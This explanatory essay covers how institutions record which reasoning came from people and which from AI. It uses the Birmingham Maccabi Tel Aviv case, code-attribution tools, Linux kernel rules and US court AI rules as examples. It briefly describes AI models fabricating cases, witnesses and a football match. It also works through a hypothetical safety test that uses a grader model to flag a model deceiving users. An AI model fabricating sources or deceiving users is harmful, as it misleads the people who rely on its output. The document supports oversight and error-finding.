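# Recording which reasoning came from people and which from AI in high-stakes decisions

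## What is a record of human and AI reasoning, and what is it for?

A provenance record shows where a finding, text or decision came from, including which people and AI systems worked on it and how. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), which introduces a set of web standards for exchanging such information, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Most offices have long relied on signatures, files of notes and colleagues' memories for this information. These work less well when a language model (software that writes text in answer to typed instructions) has drafted the risk assessment or summarised the witness statements, because the person who used the model may not mention it and nobody can question the model later about its reasoning, as they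 could a colleague.

Institutions keep several kinds of provenance record, and they are easy to confuse. Take an analyst at a police force who has to assess the risk of disorder at a football match. The analyst asks a language model for an assessment, cuts part of the answer, rewrites the rest and sends it to a commander, who approves it. The force could keep any of these:

| Kind of record | What it is | What it would hold here |
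|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A statement by the person responsible that they did or did not use AI, with or without details | "I used a language model in preparing this assessment" |
| Contribution log | A record that assigns particular tasks or steps to particular people or AI systems | The model listed past incidents and drafted the summary; the analyst set the risk rating |
| Process log | A record that staff or software make while the work goes on | The analyst's prompts, the model's answers, every edit and its time |
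| Sign-off | The recorded approval by which a named person takes responsibility | The commander's name, the date and the version approved |

A one-sentence disclosure may be enough for minor uses of AI. In *Disclosure is not documentation*, Cwik (2026) accepts a brief statement where a researcher used AI for spelling or grammar, but wants a structured record once AI has affected analysis, interpretation or drafting. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for systematic reviews (studies that gather and combine the published evidence on a question), includes a contribution log that shows which data fields AI filled in beforehand, which ones people entered, and which ones somebody then confirmed against the source document. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a way to condense a process log by picking out the points where a research project changed direction and listing,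 in two columns, what the human and the AI each contributed to the change.

When a record is made also matters. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that a record written after the decision may be accurate, but readers cannot tell it from a rationalisation. Brandes draws this point from American administrative law, in which courts judge a government agency on the reasons it gave when it acted and distrust new reasons offered later. This favours process logs. When the designers of a disclosure tool consulted researchers for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), some proposed noting AI use as it happens, but others worried that logging would turn disclosure into monitoring. The designers built a form for authors to fill in.

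### What the record is about

Whatever its form, a record can document that someone used AI, which words or files the AI produced, or which judgments it shaped.

The fact that AI was used is the easiest thing to record and the least informative. As *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out, a line such as "AI was used for manuscript preparation" could mean that AI corrected the language or that it supplied the conceptual framing, and could refer to a single prompt or a long exchange.

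Recording which words came from the model is more useful, but it can still mislead. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two students. One types every word of an essay, but the AI proposed the thesis and restructured key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the model only to write them up. A record of who produced the words would credit the first student with the AI's ideas and the AI with the second student's. The police analyst could be in either position. Even if the analyst replaces all of the model's wording, the model may still have chosen which earlier matches to mention, and so whether the visiting fans appear dangerous or at risk.

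The same thing happens even when the AI doesn't draft the decision. The trade publication TechTarget gives the example of hiring software that interviews candidates, summarises their answers and scores them. A recruiter still makes the choice, but bases it on the summary and the score. An ordinary audit trail would show that the recruiter approved a candidate at a certain time, but not what the recruiter saw or what the summary left out.

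Judgments are hard to record because people can use the same AI output in different ways. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, separates routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which a person uses the model's output as a basis for deciding what to claim or which evidence counts. Asking a model for a list of candidate references is routine if the author assesses each source and does not treat the list as complete, but cognitive if the list settles what the author considers. The prompt and the answer could be identical in both cases, so a log of them would not distinguish the two. A similar problem arose in *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of people editing images with AI. Participants credited themselves and the AI with different decisions inside a single edited region, and repeated revisions could mean that someone was still directing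 the result or that they had eventually given up.

Asking people afterwards is not a safe way round the problem. Kim and colleagues traced who had introduced each requirement in 638 logged conversations with chatbots, and found that the models' share grew as the requirements became more specific. When ten users then saw an analysis of their own conversations, their view of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Ten is a small group, but the shift is large. (Some researchers go further and doubt that joint work has a boundary to find, a condition they call contribution dissolution.)

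A reader of a decision most needs to know about the judgments behind it. If the model supplied only the phrasing, someone can reword the assessment without affecting the decision, but if it supplied the reason for treating the fans as dangerous and that reason is bad, the decision is poorly supported no matter who typed it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses the example of peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. One reviewer has AI polish a review they worked out alone, while another submits objections that a model generated and that they could not defend. Both would tick the same box on a disclosure form. Ye calls the problem in the second review "unowned judgment".

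A provenance record shows what text a system returned to a particular prompt and what a particular person then did with it. This is a more modest claim than an explanation of how the model works, which concerns the computation inside the model and which researchers have built many tools to produce. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, observe that problems with automated decisions often start outside that computation, in the purpose someone chose for the system, the assumptions behind its design, or how staff used it. They therefore want records from the whole process, from commissioning the system to investigating its effects, and call a process that has them "reviewable". Asking the model for its reasons can't replace these records, because two runs of a model can give the same answer and equally plausible explanations after different internal computations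 (*Towards Computational Provenance*, 2026).

### What people want from it

People use such records to find errors, assign responsibility, judge from outside how much to rely on a finding, challenge decisions that affect them, and assign credit. An English case shows most of these needs at once and how much they differ.

In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on sports events, decided on advice from West Midlands Police that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. After public criticism the group met again on 24 October, and the police gave it a written report mentioning a 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. On 1 December the chief constable told MPs that the reference came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that it came from a Google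 search and that the force did not use AI. On 12 January, eighty days after the meeting, he wrote to correct this, saying the source was Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee sets out this sequence in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

To find errors, a reader needs a record of where each claim came from. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in the police report. Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee called the West Ham match an AI hallucination, meaning a falsehood that a model presents as fact. The police report also gave 5,000 as the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam when Maccabi Tel Aviv played there in 2024, but that number seems to have come from people. The chief constable described it to MPs as a "professional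 assumption", and Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris. A disclosure at the top of the report would have led readers to suspect that Copilot had caused both mistakes. The human part of the record was missing as well, because the officer who spoke to the Dutch police had turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of them.

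Assigning responsibility requires knowing who did what. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating five people. It alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that a senior officer who led the work of compiling the report failed to ensure its accuracy. It is also examining whether the former chief constable scrutinised the report enough. The IOPC had reviewed more than 600 pieces of evidence but had reached no finding on any of these matters. A sign-off would have identified one of these three people, while a contribution log would have identified all three and shown what each did.

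The safety advisory group, by contrast, had to decide how much weight to give the police report without the time or clearance to go through raw intelligence. Its members would have gained little from a transcript of prompts, but a short note of which statements the force had validated would have helped, since, according to Cooke, some had never passed through its intelligence unit. In academic publishing, *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* similarly proposes that authors give journal editors a full account of their AI use and give readers one in proportion to the risk, because editors must assess the work's reliability, while a note about grammar checks adds little for anyone else.

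Readers and writers also disagree about how necessary it is to disclose AI use. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people hypothetical writing situations and found that those in the reader's role thought disclosure more necessary than those in the writer's role did. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary, while writers thought it less so. If this also holds in real situations, an institution that lets writers decide what to disclose will get the least disclosure about AI-led work, which is where readers most want it.

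A supporter who could not buy a ticket needs to know the facts the decision rested on, the rule that allowed it, who had the authority to apply that rule, and where to object. Brandes argues that a decision record must serve four uses: explaining the decision, limiting what people may take it to mean, working it through again, and challenging it. Existing formats may not support challenges. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that restrict a user's content must give reasons and file them in a public database, but Brandes found that the database format has no place for how to challenge the decision.

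Credit matters to students, scientists and journalists, but hardly at all to the football supporter. It depends on who had the ideas and who did the work, which is why the two students in the example from Kim and colleagues deserve different marks. Using a record to assign credit can also make it less useful for other purposes. Ye points out that people who expect a process log to count against them have reason to move to private tools that nobody logs, and then the log doesn't help find errors either.

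### Is a responsible person enough?

Some people think most of this effort is misplaced because, if a named person answers for the result, it should not matter how it was produced. Schuklenk (2026), an editor of *Bioethics* for 25 years, argues this in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*. On this view, a journal exists to certify that a paper is competent and original, and many journals already hide authors' names from reviewers because the names have no bearing on merit. Editors also cannot police the origin of a text, because detection software is unreliable and nobody can verify what authors report about themselves. A journal instead needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for the claims and sources and suffers professionally if they are false. Employers and funders can look into credit if they care about it.

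In medicine, Stefanacci, in *A Costly Misdiagnosis*, would likewise drop the yes-or-no disclosure and ask authors whether they can defend everything they have signed. Some courts base their rules on the same view. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, presents a philosophical version, that a sound argument is sound whether it came from solitary reflection or from prompting a machine, and then argues against it.

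The view is stronger than advocates of record-keeping tend to admit. Anyone who had looked up West Ham's fixtures would have caught the false match without knowing that Copilot was involved, and requiring someone to check would have done more good than requiring disclosure. Mirończuk, who does not oppose documentation, agrees that even a detailed disclosure cannot show that an author understands a claim and can defend it.

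But Schuklenk is writing about papers, whose arguments and references reviewers can test. Loi replies that even in ethics this is not enough, because philosophers disagree about what makes ethical work good, and a record of the process lets each school judge by its own standard. Whether or not that is true of ethics, decisions present a similar difficulty. Brandes is concerned with claims that neither inspection nor an agreed rule can settle. Whether a set of football supporters is too dangerous to admit is surely such a question, and the safety advisory group could not answer it just by reading what was written.

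Birmingham also had people to hold responsible, since the most senior level of the force had approved the report. Yet the chief constable twice gave Parliament the wrong origin for the West Ham claim. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot. Cooke found a more serious fault, a slant in the evidence that he attributed to confirmation bias, and checking sentences one at a time will not reliably expose a slant. Copilot had supplied some of the claims about Amsterdam, but it is unclear how much it shaped the officers' view of the fans, and the Committee found it hard to say why the inaccurate account took hold at all. With a guarantor in place, the force would know whom to discipline for that, but it would still need a record of what its officers had read and when they made up their minds to know what to change.

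## What does such a record contain?

Such a record has to tie each document to the step that produced it and to whoever carried out that step. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general scheme for this, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013). It uses entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a printed book or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software.

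Seven relations connect them. Here they are for the invented police analyst's football assessment:

| Relation in PROV | What it connects | In the football example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity and an entity it drew on | Writing the assessment used the model's answer |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity and the activity that produced it | The assessment came out of the writing |
| wasInformedBy | Two activities, when something passed between them | The writing depended on an earlier search for past matches |
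| wasDerivedFrom | An entity and an earlier entity that affected it | The assessment descends from the model's answer |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity and an agent with a role in it | The analyst and the model both took part in the writing |
| wasAttributedTo | An entity and an agent | The assessment is the analyst's |
| actedOnBehalfOf | Two agents | The analyst acted for the police force |

Users of the standard can add times, the role each agent played and the plan an agent meant to follow, such as a checklist. They choose the level of detail, so the force could enter "writing the assessment" as one activity or split it into forty.

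Derivation is the difficult relation to record because the standard requires that some influence took place but gives no test for it. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. Similarly, the analyst may have read the model's answer and ignored it, so whoever writes the record has to judge whether the answer had any influence.

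A PROV record is therefore somebody's account of what happened. According to the documentation of prov, a software library for the standard, two people can make conflicting statements about the same thing and both will be valid. The West Midlands chief constable first attributed the West Ham claim to a Google search and later to Copilot, and records of both explanations would be valid. PROV can group statements into named bundles and record the provenance of each bundle, so that a reader can see who gave each account and when. The standard also doesn't specify how responsibility is divided. If a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, Moreau and Missier treat all of them as responsible in some way.

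PROV also predates chatbots built on large language models, and its label for software applies equally to a grammar checker and a language model. *Human–AI collaboration process*, the working rules of a research project that keeps its records in PROV terms, adds a status to each claim. Only the human author may decide to move a claim from "ai-confirmed" to "human-confirmed". When the author and an AI agent disagree about a fact, the record includes both positions, each with a quoted source, and a link that marks the two claims as contradictory.

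### Marking code line by line

Programmers can automate much of this because they already keep every version of their work. In Git, a widely used version-control system, each saved set of changes is a commit, with an author, a time and a message. The command git blame finds the commit that last changed a given line. It shows a person's name even if a model wrote the line.

*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is meant to show whether code came from a person or AI, which git blame does not. A trace lists the files in a commit and, for each file, the ranges of lines that came from a particular conversation with a model. Each range can be labelled human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include the model's identifier, a link to the conversation and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) that helps software find the lines again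 after somebody moves them. To learn where line 50 came from, a reader runs git blame to get the commit, opens the trace for that commit and looks for the range that includes line 50.

The format lets a trace state that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file without identifying the model or the conversation. The label "mixed" covers both a person's edits to AI code and AI's edits to a person's code, which are very different histories. Cursor explicitly excludes any assessment of whether the AI's contribution is good.

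Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, collects similar data as the programmer works. Each time an AI agent edits a file, the tool compares the file with its previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. Lines the programmer types before the agent's next run count as human-written. When the programmer commits, the tool saves these marks in a git note, which is attached to the commit without changing it. The note lists which session produced which lines, along with the model, the human author and a link to the full conversation. Git AI's makers reject the approach of AI detectors, which guess from the code who wrote it.

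Hand editing blurs these labels. Git AI's statistics count each added line as human, AI or unknown, with no class for mixed work. On Cursor's forum, in *AI Code Tracking API's Core Data Mechanism*, the user lary asked whether a single human edit turns an AI line into a human one or whether Cursor applies a threshold. The reply was that Cursor also tracks later edits, which doesn't answer the question. The word "accepted" can also mislead. In Git AI it describes AI lines that somebody committed without editing, so the figure would be the same whether the programmer studied every line or read none of them.

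### Six questions about a text

Counting lines works less well for a risk assessment, because a person can retype all of the model's text and keep its argument. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* replaces the single label with six scales, or facets. Its author, Geraldo Xexéo, proposes form, generation and evaluation as the core set for everyday use, and adds intent, control and traceability for documents that may need an audit.

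| Facet | Levels, from lowest to highest | What it adds to "AI was used" |
|---|---|---|
| Form (F0–F4) | No change; spelling; grammar; local style; restructuring of the whole argument | Whether the editing could have altered the meaning |
| Generation (G0–G5) | Human-written; AI completes phrases; short prompt; detailed prompt; long conversation; designed multi-step process | How the words came about |
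| Evaluation (E0–E4) | No review; software only; a person checked parts; a person checked everything; several stages or independent checkers | Whether anybody checked the result |
| Intent (I0–I4) | None or unspecified; language correction; reworking existing text; new text; ideas and framing | Whether the model supplied the thinking |
| Control (C0–C4) | Human; AI within narrow limits; guided exchange; AI produces and a person approves; largely automatic | Who steered the work |
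| Traceability (T0–T4) | No record; informal notes; some prompts; full logs and drafts; proof that outsiders can verify | Whether anyone can check the other five answers |

The police analyst who replaced all of the model's wording but kept its framing could honestly report G0 for generation and I4 for intent. A single label would hide the combination that matters most to the commander.

Choosing a level is harder than it looks. Xexéo rates the article itself T2 in one place and T3 in another. Xexéo also rates it E3, which the article defines as a person having reviewed the entire text, but justifies this by saying that the author reviewed the conceptual structure and main claims. Xexéo warns that extra facets can bring inconsistency, fatigue and false precision, and wants researchers to test whether different people would rate the same writing process alike. Until they do, a code such as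 I4 is best read as the author's opinion.

### The fields of a process log

Checking such an opinion requires a process log. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (Spinellis, 2026) proposes fields for programmers to attach to each commit: the tool, the model, a summary of the task, each prompt and response, the model's reasoning text, the amount of text it processed, and the AI's role, such as design or bug-fixing. The list has no field for what the programmer did with the response. Readers can often work that out for code by comparing the response with the committed lines. This is much harder for a memo or a set of gradings, so a log of decisions also needs fields for what people did.

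| Field | What to keep | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact identifier and settings | Which other findings may share a fault that turns up later |
| Prompt | Full instructions and any files supplied | Whether the person had already suggested the answer |
| Output shown | What appeared on the person's screen | What the person was in a position to notice |
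| Response | What the person accepted, changed or rejected | Which of the model's suggestions survived |
| Reasons | A sentence or two, written at the time | Why the person overruled the model or agreed with it |
| Times | Start and end of each step | Whether the reading came before the conclusion |

People will be most tempted to skip the reasons, because writing them down interrupts the work. Reasons are also the hardest field to fill in later. Git AI has a command that lets a programmer ask an AI agent why it wrote a piece of code, and gives the agent access to the old conversation. This may be useful, but the model composes its answer after the fact.

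### A safety test, entry by entry

Suppose a company runs a model through 400 test conversations to see whether it will deceive a user. A second model, the grader, reads the transcripts and flags 37 that seem to show deception. An analyst reads those 37 and a random 40 of the other 363, and finds no case the grader missed. A model drafts a memo, the analyst rewrites its conclusion, and a director signs it. Each row in the record below lists one PROV activity, its agent, and its input and output entities.

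| Entry | Time | Who acted | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:00–11:20 | Test software, which an engineer started | Model under test, version 4.1; 400 scenarios | 400 transcripts |
| 2 | Mon 11:30–11:50 | Grader, version 2.3, on the analyst's behalf | The 400 transcripts; grading instructions | 37 flags, each with a quoted passage; 363 transcripts without a flag |
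| 3 | Tue 09:00 | Analyst, using a script | List of the 363 | 40 transcripts chosen at random, and the script's starting number, so that others can repeat the draw |
| 4 | Tue 09:10–12:15 | Analyst | The 37 flagged transcripts and the grader's quoted passages | 31 flags accepted, 6 rejected. Reason for one rejection: "The model is joking and the user knows it" |
| 5 | Tue 13:00–16:20 | Analyst | The 40 randomly chosen transcripts | No missed cases |
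| 6 | Wed 10:00–10:01 | Drafting model, version 5.0 | The analyst's prompt and results | Draft memo, which concludes: "The grader missed no cases" |
| 7 | Wed 10:05–10:50 | Analyst | Draft memo | Final memo. Accepted: methods and results. Rejected: the conclusion, now "No missed cases in a sample of 40; nobody has read the other 323". Reason: "The draft treats the sample as the whole" |
| 8 | Thu 16:02–16:09 | Director | Final memo | Sign-off on that version |

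Without this record, a company could truthfully describe the memo as "AI-assisted and human-reviewed". With it, a reader can work out that the analyst read only 77 of the 400 transcripts, so no person read the other 323 (81%), and that the grader's flags held up in 31 of 37 cases.

The reader can also estimate an upper limit on how many cases the grader missed. If a share *p* of the 363 unflagged transcripts contained a missed case, the chance of drawing 40 at random and finding none would be about (1 − *p*)^40, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 7%, or some 26 transcripts. This formula treats the draws as independent; an exact calculation for drawing 40 of the 363 without replacement gives 24. Adding 26 to the 31 confirmed cases means the model may have deceived the user in as many as 57 of the 400 conversations,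 or 14%, compared with 8% for the confirmed cases alone. Reading 99 of the unflagged transcripts and again finding no missed cases would have cut the bound on the miss rate to 3%.

These conclusions depend on details that a shorter record would omit. The formula applies only if the 40 transcripts were drawn at random, rather than chosen for being the shortest, for example, so the entry for the draw includes the script's starting number. The bound also covers only the misses that the analyst would recognise. The recorded times show a weakness in the design. The analyst read all the flagged transcripts on Tuesday morning and all the unflagged ones that afternoon, and so knew that the grader had passed all 40 in the second group. Somebody who expects to find nothing may read less carefully. It would have been better to shuffle the 77 transcripts together and hide the flags.

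Xexéo's facets would describe the wording of this memo quite well but would not cover its main limitation. The AI's most important contribution was sorting the transcripts, two days before anyone drafted a sentence.

### How fine should the record be?

Those calculations all need a separate verdict for each transcript the analyst read, but none needs a log of keystrokes. The right level of detail depends on what readers will want to find out, and people who choose the record's fields before working that out can end up with a record nobody defends.

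*AI Coding Assistants*, a set of rules for contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, asked them to name the AI tool and model version in each commit, for example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. When a developer asked in July 2026 why anybody needed this, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons in an email on *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. If a court ruled against a model on copyright, or a model turned out to tend to produce certain security flaws, the project could find the affected commits. Corbet would not guess whether either use would prove worthwhile. *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (Layton, 2026) proposed dropping the rule because not everyone followed it, it gave AI companies free advertising and its purpose was unclear.

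Others wanted different information. Jori Koolstra, whom Stoakes (2026) quotes in the same discussion, thought the important information was the task the model had done, since this could affect how a reviewer approached the code. One developer suggested labels from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner (2026) replied that each part of the kernel should set its own rule. Brauner's patch, which Corbet then circulated for comment, cut the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags anyway. Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an AI agent could easily add a few words about its role, such as design or tests.

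By September, the Linux kernel rules required only the short tag. In October, Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that this requirement was being dropped, and by November the rules had no section on attribution. They still required a human contributor to review all AI-generated code, take full responsibility for it and sign, and they did not allow AI agents to sign.

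LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily know whether AI wrote the faulty code. The post quotes a report that maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter that introduces it instead of the permanent changelog. The objection is fair, although the short "LLM" tag was hardly an adequate record. Corbet's two uses needed the name of the model and Koolstra's needed the task, and the tag gave neither. Because some contributors left it out, its absence did not show that a person had written the code.

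At the other extreme, Kim and colleagues traced who introduced each requirement in a conversation. Their method uses a model to split the conversation into small actions, extract every requirement, record who created, revised or deleted it, and infer which earlier actions prompted it. By this measure, AI accounted for 11 to 26% of the contribution to shaping goals, depending on the kind of task. The method also picks up indirect influence. In a small hand-coded sample, 60% of the AI's indirect influence on users' requirements came from showing them something, such as a draft, that they then wanted to refine or change. The analyst's new conclusion in the safety memo could be an example, since the draft's overstatement may have prompted the careful wording that replaced it.

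This kind of detail comes from a model's interpretation of the log. Kim and colleagues found such interpretations more than 90% accurate when people checked samples. That is accurate enough for studying hundreds of conversations, but not for deciding whether one analyst's judgment was their own. An institution that uses such an analysis should store it separately from the log and record which model produced it, much as PROV keeps different accounts in different bundles.

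### What detailed logging costs

The storage such a record needs is easy to underestimate. Spinellis illustrates the proposed fields with a tiny job in which a programmer asks for a small space below a title, then a slightly larger one. The model wrote fewer than 3,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) but took in more than 475,000, about 160 times as many. Most of that was cached text, which a log could store once and point to afterwards. Git AI stores conversations outside the code repository, on the programmer's machine, in its own cloud or on a customer's server, and links to them. Agent Trace leaves storage to its users, and the conversation links in its full example record lead to Cursor's servers. If somebody deletes the conversation there, the trace still attributes lines 42 to 67 to a model, but readers can no longer follow the link to the prompt.

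Prompts also contain things that people want to keep private. Another tool that uses git notes, whogitit, removes sensitive data from every prompt before storing it. This protects the programmer but may also remove what a later reader needs. Even a model's name can be confidential, because some developers work with unreleased products, as Theodore Tso pointed out in the kernel discussion (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026). Publishing the scenarios from a safety test creates another problem, because developers could train later models on them. The company in the example could publish its counts and sampling method and show the transcripts only to an outside examiner. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of each transcript, so that the examiner can check that nobody has replaced one.

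The harm to staff may be the hardest to limit. Git AI's makers promise that it uses no keyloggers, but employers can install it on every programmer's computer. Its version for teams breaks results down by contributor and helps managers identify who uses AI agents effectively. Its statistics include the time spent waiting for the AI. In the safety test, the times that show when the analyst read the unflagged transcripts also show a pace of five minutes per transcript. A manager who sets a target of three minutes will get either faster reading and a less reliable bound on the miss rate, or an analyst who leaves transcripts open without reading them. The company could reduce that risk by showing the times only to the people who check the finding and by keeping the times out of performance reviews.

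## What must courts be told about AI use?

Courts began writing rules on AI because lawyers were citing cases that do not exist. A language model may answer a request for precedents by inventing one, with a believable name and a quotation. A lawyer who files it without checking misleads the judge and makes the other side search for a decision that does not exist. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations* reports that American courts and opposing lawyers caught more than 1,500 AI fabrications in three years, over 650 of them in 2026. Some fabrications go beyond case law. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reported that a New Mexico lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction filed a brief containing witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

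Courts have adopted two kinds of rule, often together. A disclosure rule requires filers to state whether they used AI. A verification duty requires a named person to check the work, whether or not anyone discloses AI use.

A hypothetical appeal helps to compare disclosure rules. A lawyer asks a model how to attack a judgment. The model suggests arguing that the trial judge put the burden of proof on the wrong party, and lists six cases in support. A paralegal confirms that all six exist. The lawyer reads them, drops two, writes the argument from scratch and signs the brief. What the appeal judges can learn about who did the reasoning depends on the disclosure rule.

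### Rules that require disclosure

Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado requires a certificate with every filing. Under her *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, the certificate must state whether anyone used generative AI to prepare the filing, and everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. If anyone did use AI, each signer must also certify that a person checked any language the AI drafted, including any that someone later edited, and that the cited authorities are real.

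The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, reports a failed challenge to what appears to be this order. The challenger's objections included work product (a lawyer's preparatory material, which American law largely protects from opponents) and legislating from the bench. The court found no merit in either argument.

Since May 2025, José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, has required filers to identify the portions of a filing that AI generated, name the tools they used and certify that they have checked every citation, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (2025).

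The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New Orleans, considered requiring a similar certificate for all its filings. Its proposed Rule 32.3, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, would have required filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI in drafting the document or that a person had reviewed and approved all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis". An article in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal well-intentioned but largely redundant, and warned of satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about the certificate. In the invented appeal, the other side might demand the lawyer's prompts to prove the certificate false. The court dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

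A disclosure rule must also define what people have to disclose, which is hard to do. *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence*, from California's Santa Clara County Superior Court, defines AI as technology that lets machines reason, learn and act in ways that typically require human intelligence. That might include an ordinary legal search engine. The rule defines generative AI more narrowly, as systems that produce new content in response to a user, but it allows for systems that draw on proprietary databases. A lawyer who reads the automatic summary at the top of a database search has arguably used generative AI, perhaps without thinking of it as AI.

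### Rules that require checking

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, required one litigant to disclose any AI use before it adopted a verification duty for everyone. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, the Tenth Circuit (2025) ordered the litigant to state under penalty of perjury whether she had used a generative AI tool for her filings, and to verify that her citations referred to real cases. Two months later, the court dealt with false AI-generated material again in a case against Frontier Airlines (Colorado Politics, 2026).

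The Tenth Circuit proposed a general rule in September 2026. Lawyers already had to check their filings, but according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that it kept seeing AI-assisted documents whose authors had not done so. Few people commented on the draft. The court posted its final rules on 20 November, and its *FRAP and Local Rules* page gives 1 January 2027 as their effective date. No other federal appeals court has a rule of its own on AI.

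*10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human has verified all the authorities and quotations they cite. *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, adds that the person checking must confirm that each source exists, that the quotations and references are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. Checking that the decisions support the arguments takes the most work, since a model can cite a real case for a proposition the case does not support. Factual claims must also have support in the case record, which would catch invented testimony like that in the New Mexico brief.

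The sanctions are severe. The court can punish the lawyer who signed, the client or both, on its own initiative or at an opponent's request. It can impose fines, make the offender pay the other side's costs and legal fees, and start disciplinary proceedings that may end the lawyer's right to appear before the court. It can also treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or leave the judgment under appeal in place, so a client could lose an appeal because a lawyer did not look up a case.

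Press accounts differ on whether every filing needs the certificate or only those prepared with AI. InternetUA describes the draft as applying where the filer used AI, while РАПСИ describes the final certificate as a general requirement. The certificate shows judges whether AI was used only if the requirement is limited to AI-assisted filings, in which case a filing without one implies that nobody used AI.

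Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges also require filers to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, and threaten sanctions that could end a case. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas at first required only people without lawyers to check AI output. It decided to extend this duty to all litigants from December 2025 after seeing a growing number of filings with unchecked AI material, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

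Who does the checking can also matter. Judge Wang accepts review by any human, but Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) concerns a stricter standard that the paralegal's check in the invented appeal would not have met.

Here is what the appeal judges would learn about that brief under four of these rules:

| Rule | What the filing would state | What the judges still would not know |
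|---|---|---|
| Judge Wang's order | Somebody used AI; who drafted the brief; the cases are real | What the AI was used for |
| Judge Arteaga's policy | The tool's name; which passages AI generated (here, probably none); somebody checked the citations | That the tool suggested the argument |
| Fifth Circuit's proposal | Either that a person had approved the AI's text or, since the lawyer wrote every word, that nobody used AI "in drafting" | Where the argument came from |
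| Tenth Circuit's rule | A person verified the authorities and quotations | Where the argument came from and possibly whether anyone used AI |

Under all four policies, the judges would not learn that the model had found the argument. Judge Arteaga's policy is the most detailed, but it tracks the wording, which the lawyer had rewritten. Kim and colleagues showed the same weakness with their two students.

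This may not matter much for a legal argument. The judges can read the four cases and decide whether the trial judge misplaced the burden of proof, and the answer is the same whoever thought of the point. The model may have left out a case that went the other way. Neither a disclosure nor a citation check would reveal the omission, but the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for it.

It is less clear whether either kind of rule reduces fabrication. National Law Review argues that disclosure rules have failed because they don't change how lawyers behave and add nothing practical to Rule 11, the federal rule that already makes lawyers answer for the accuracy of what they file. But its national count of fabrications doesn't compare courts that have disclosure rules with courts that don't. Lawyers have also come to use AI more, so the number might have been higher without the rules.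 If restating Rule 11 is pointless, that also counts against verification duties, though the Tenth Circuit does add a list of things to check and a specific penalty for each side to point to.

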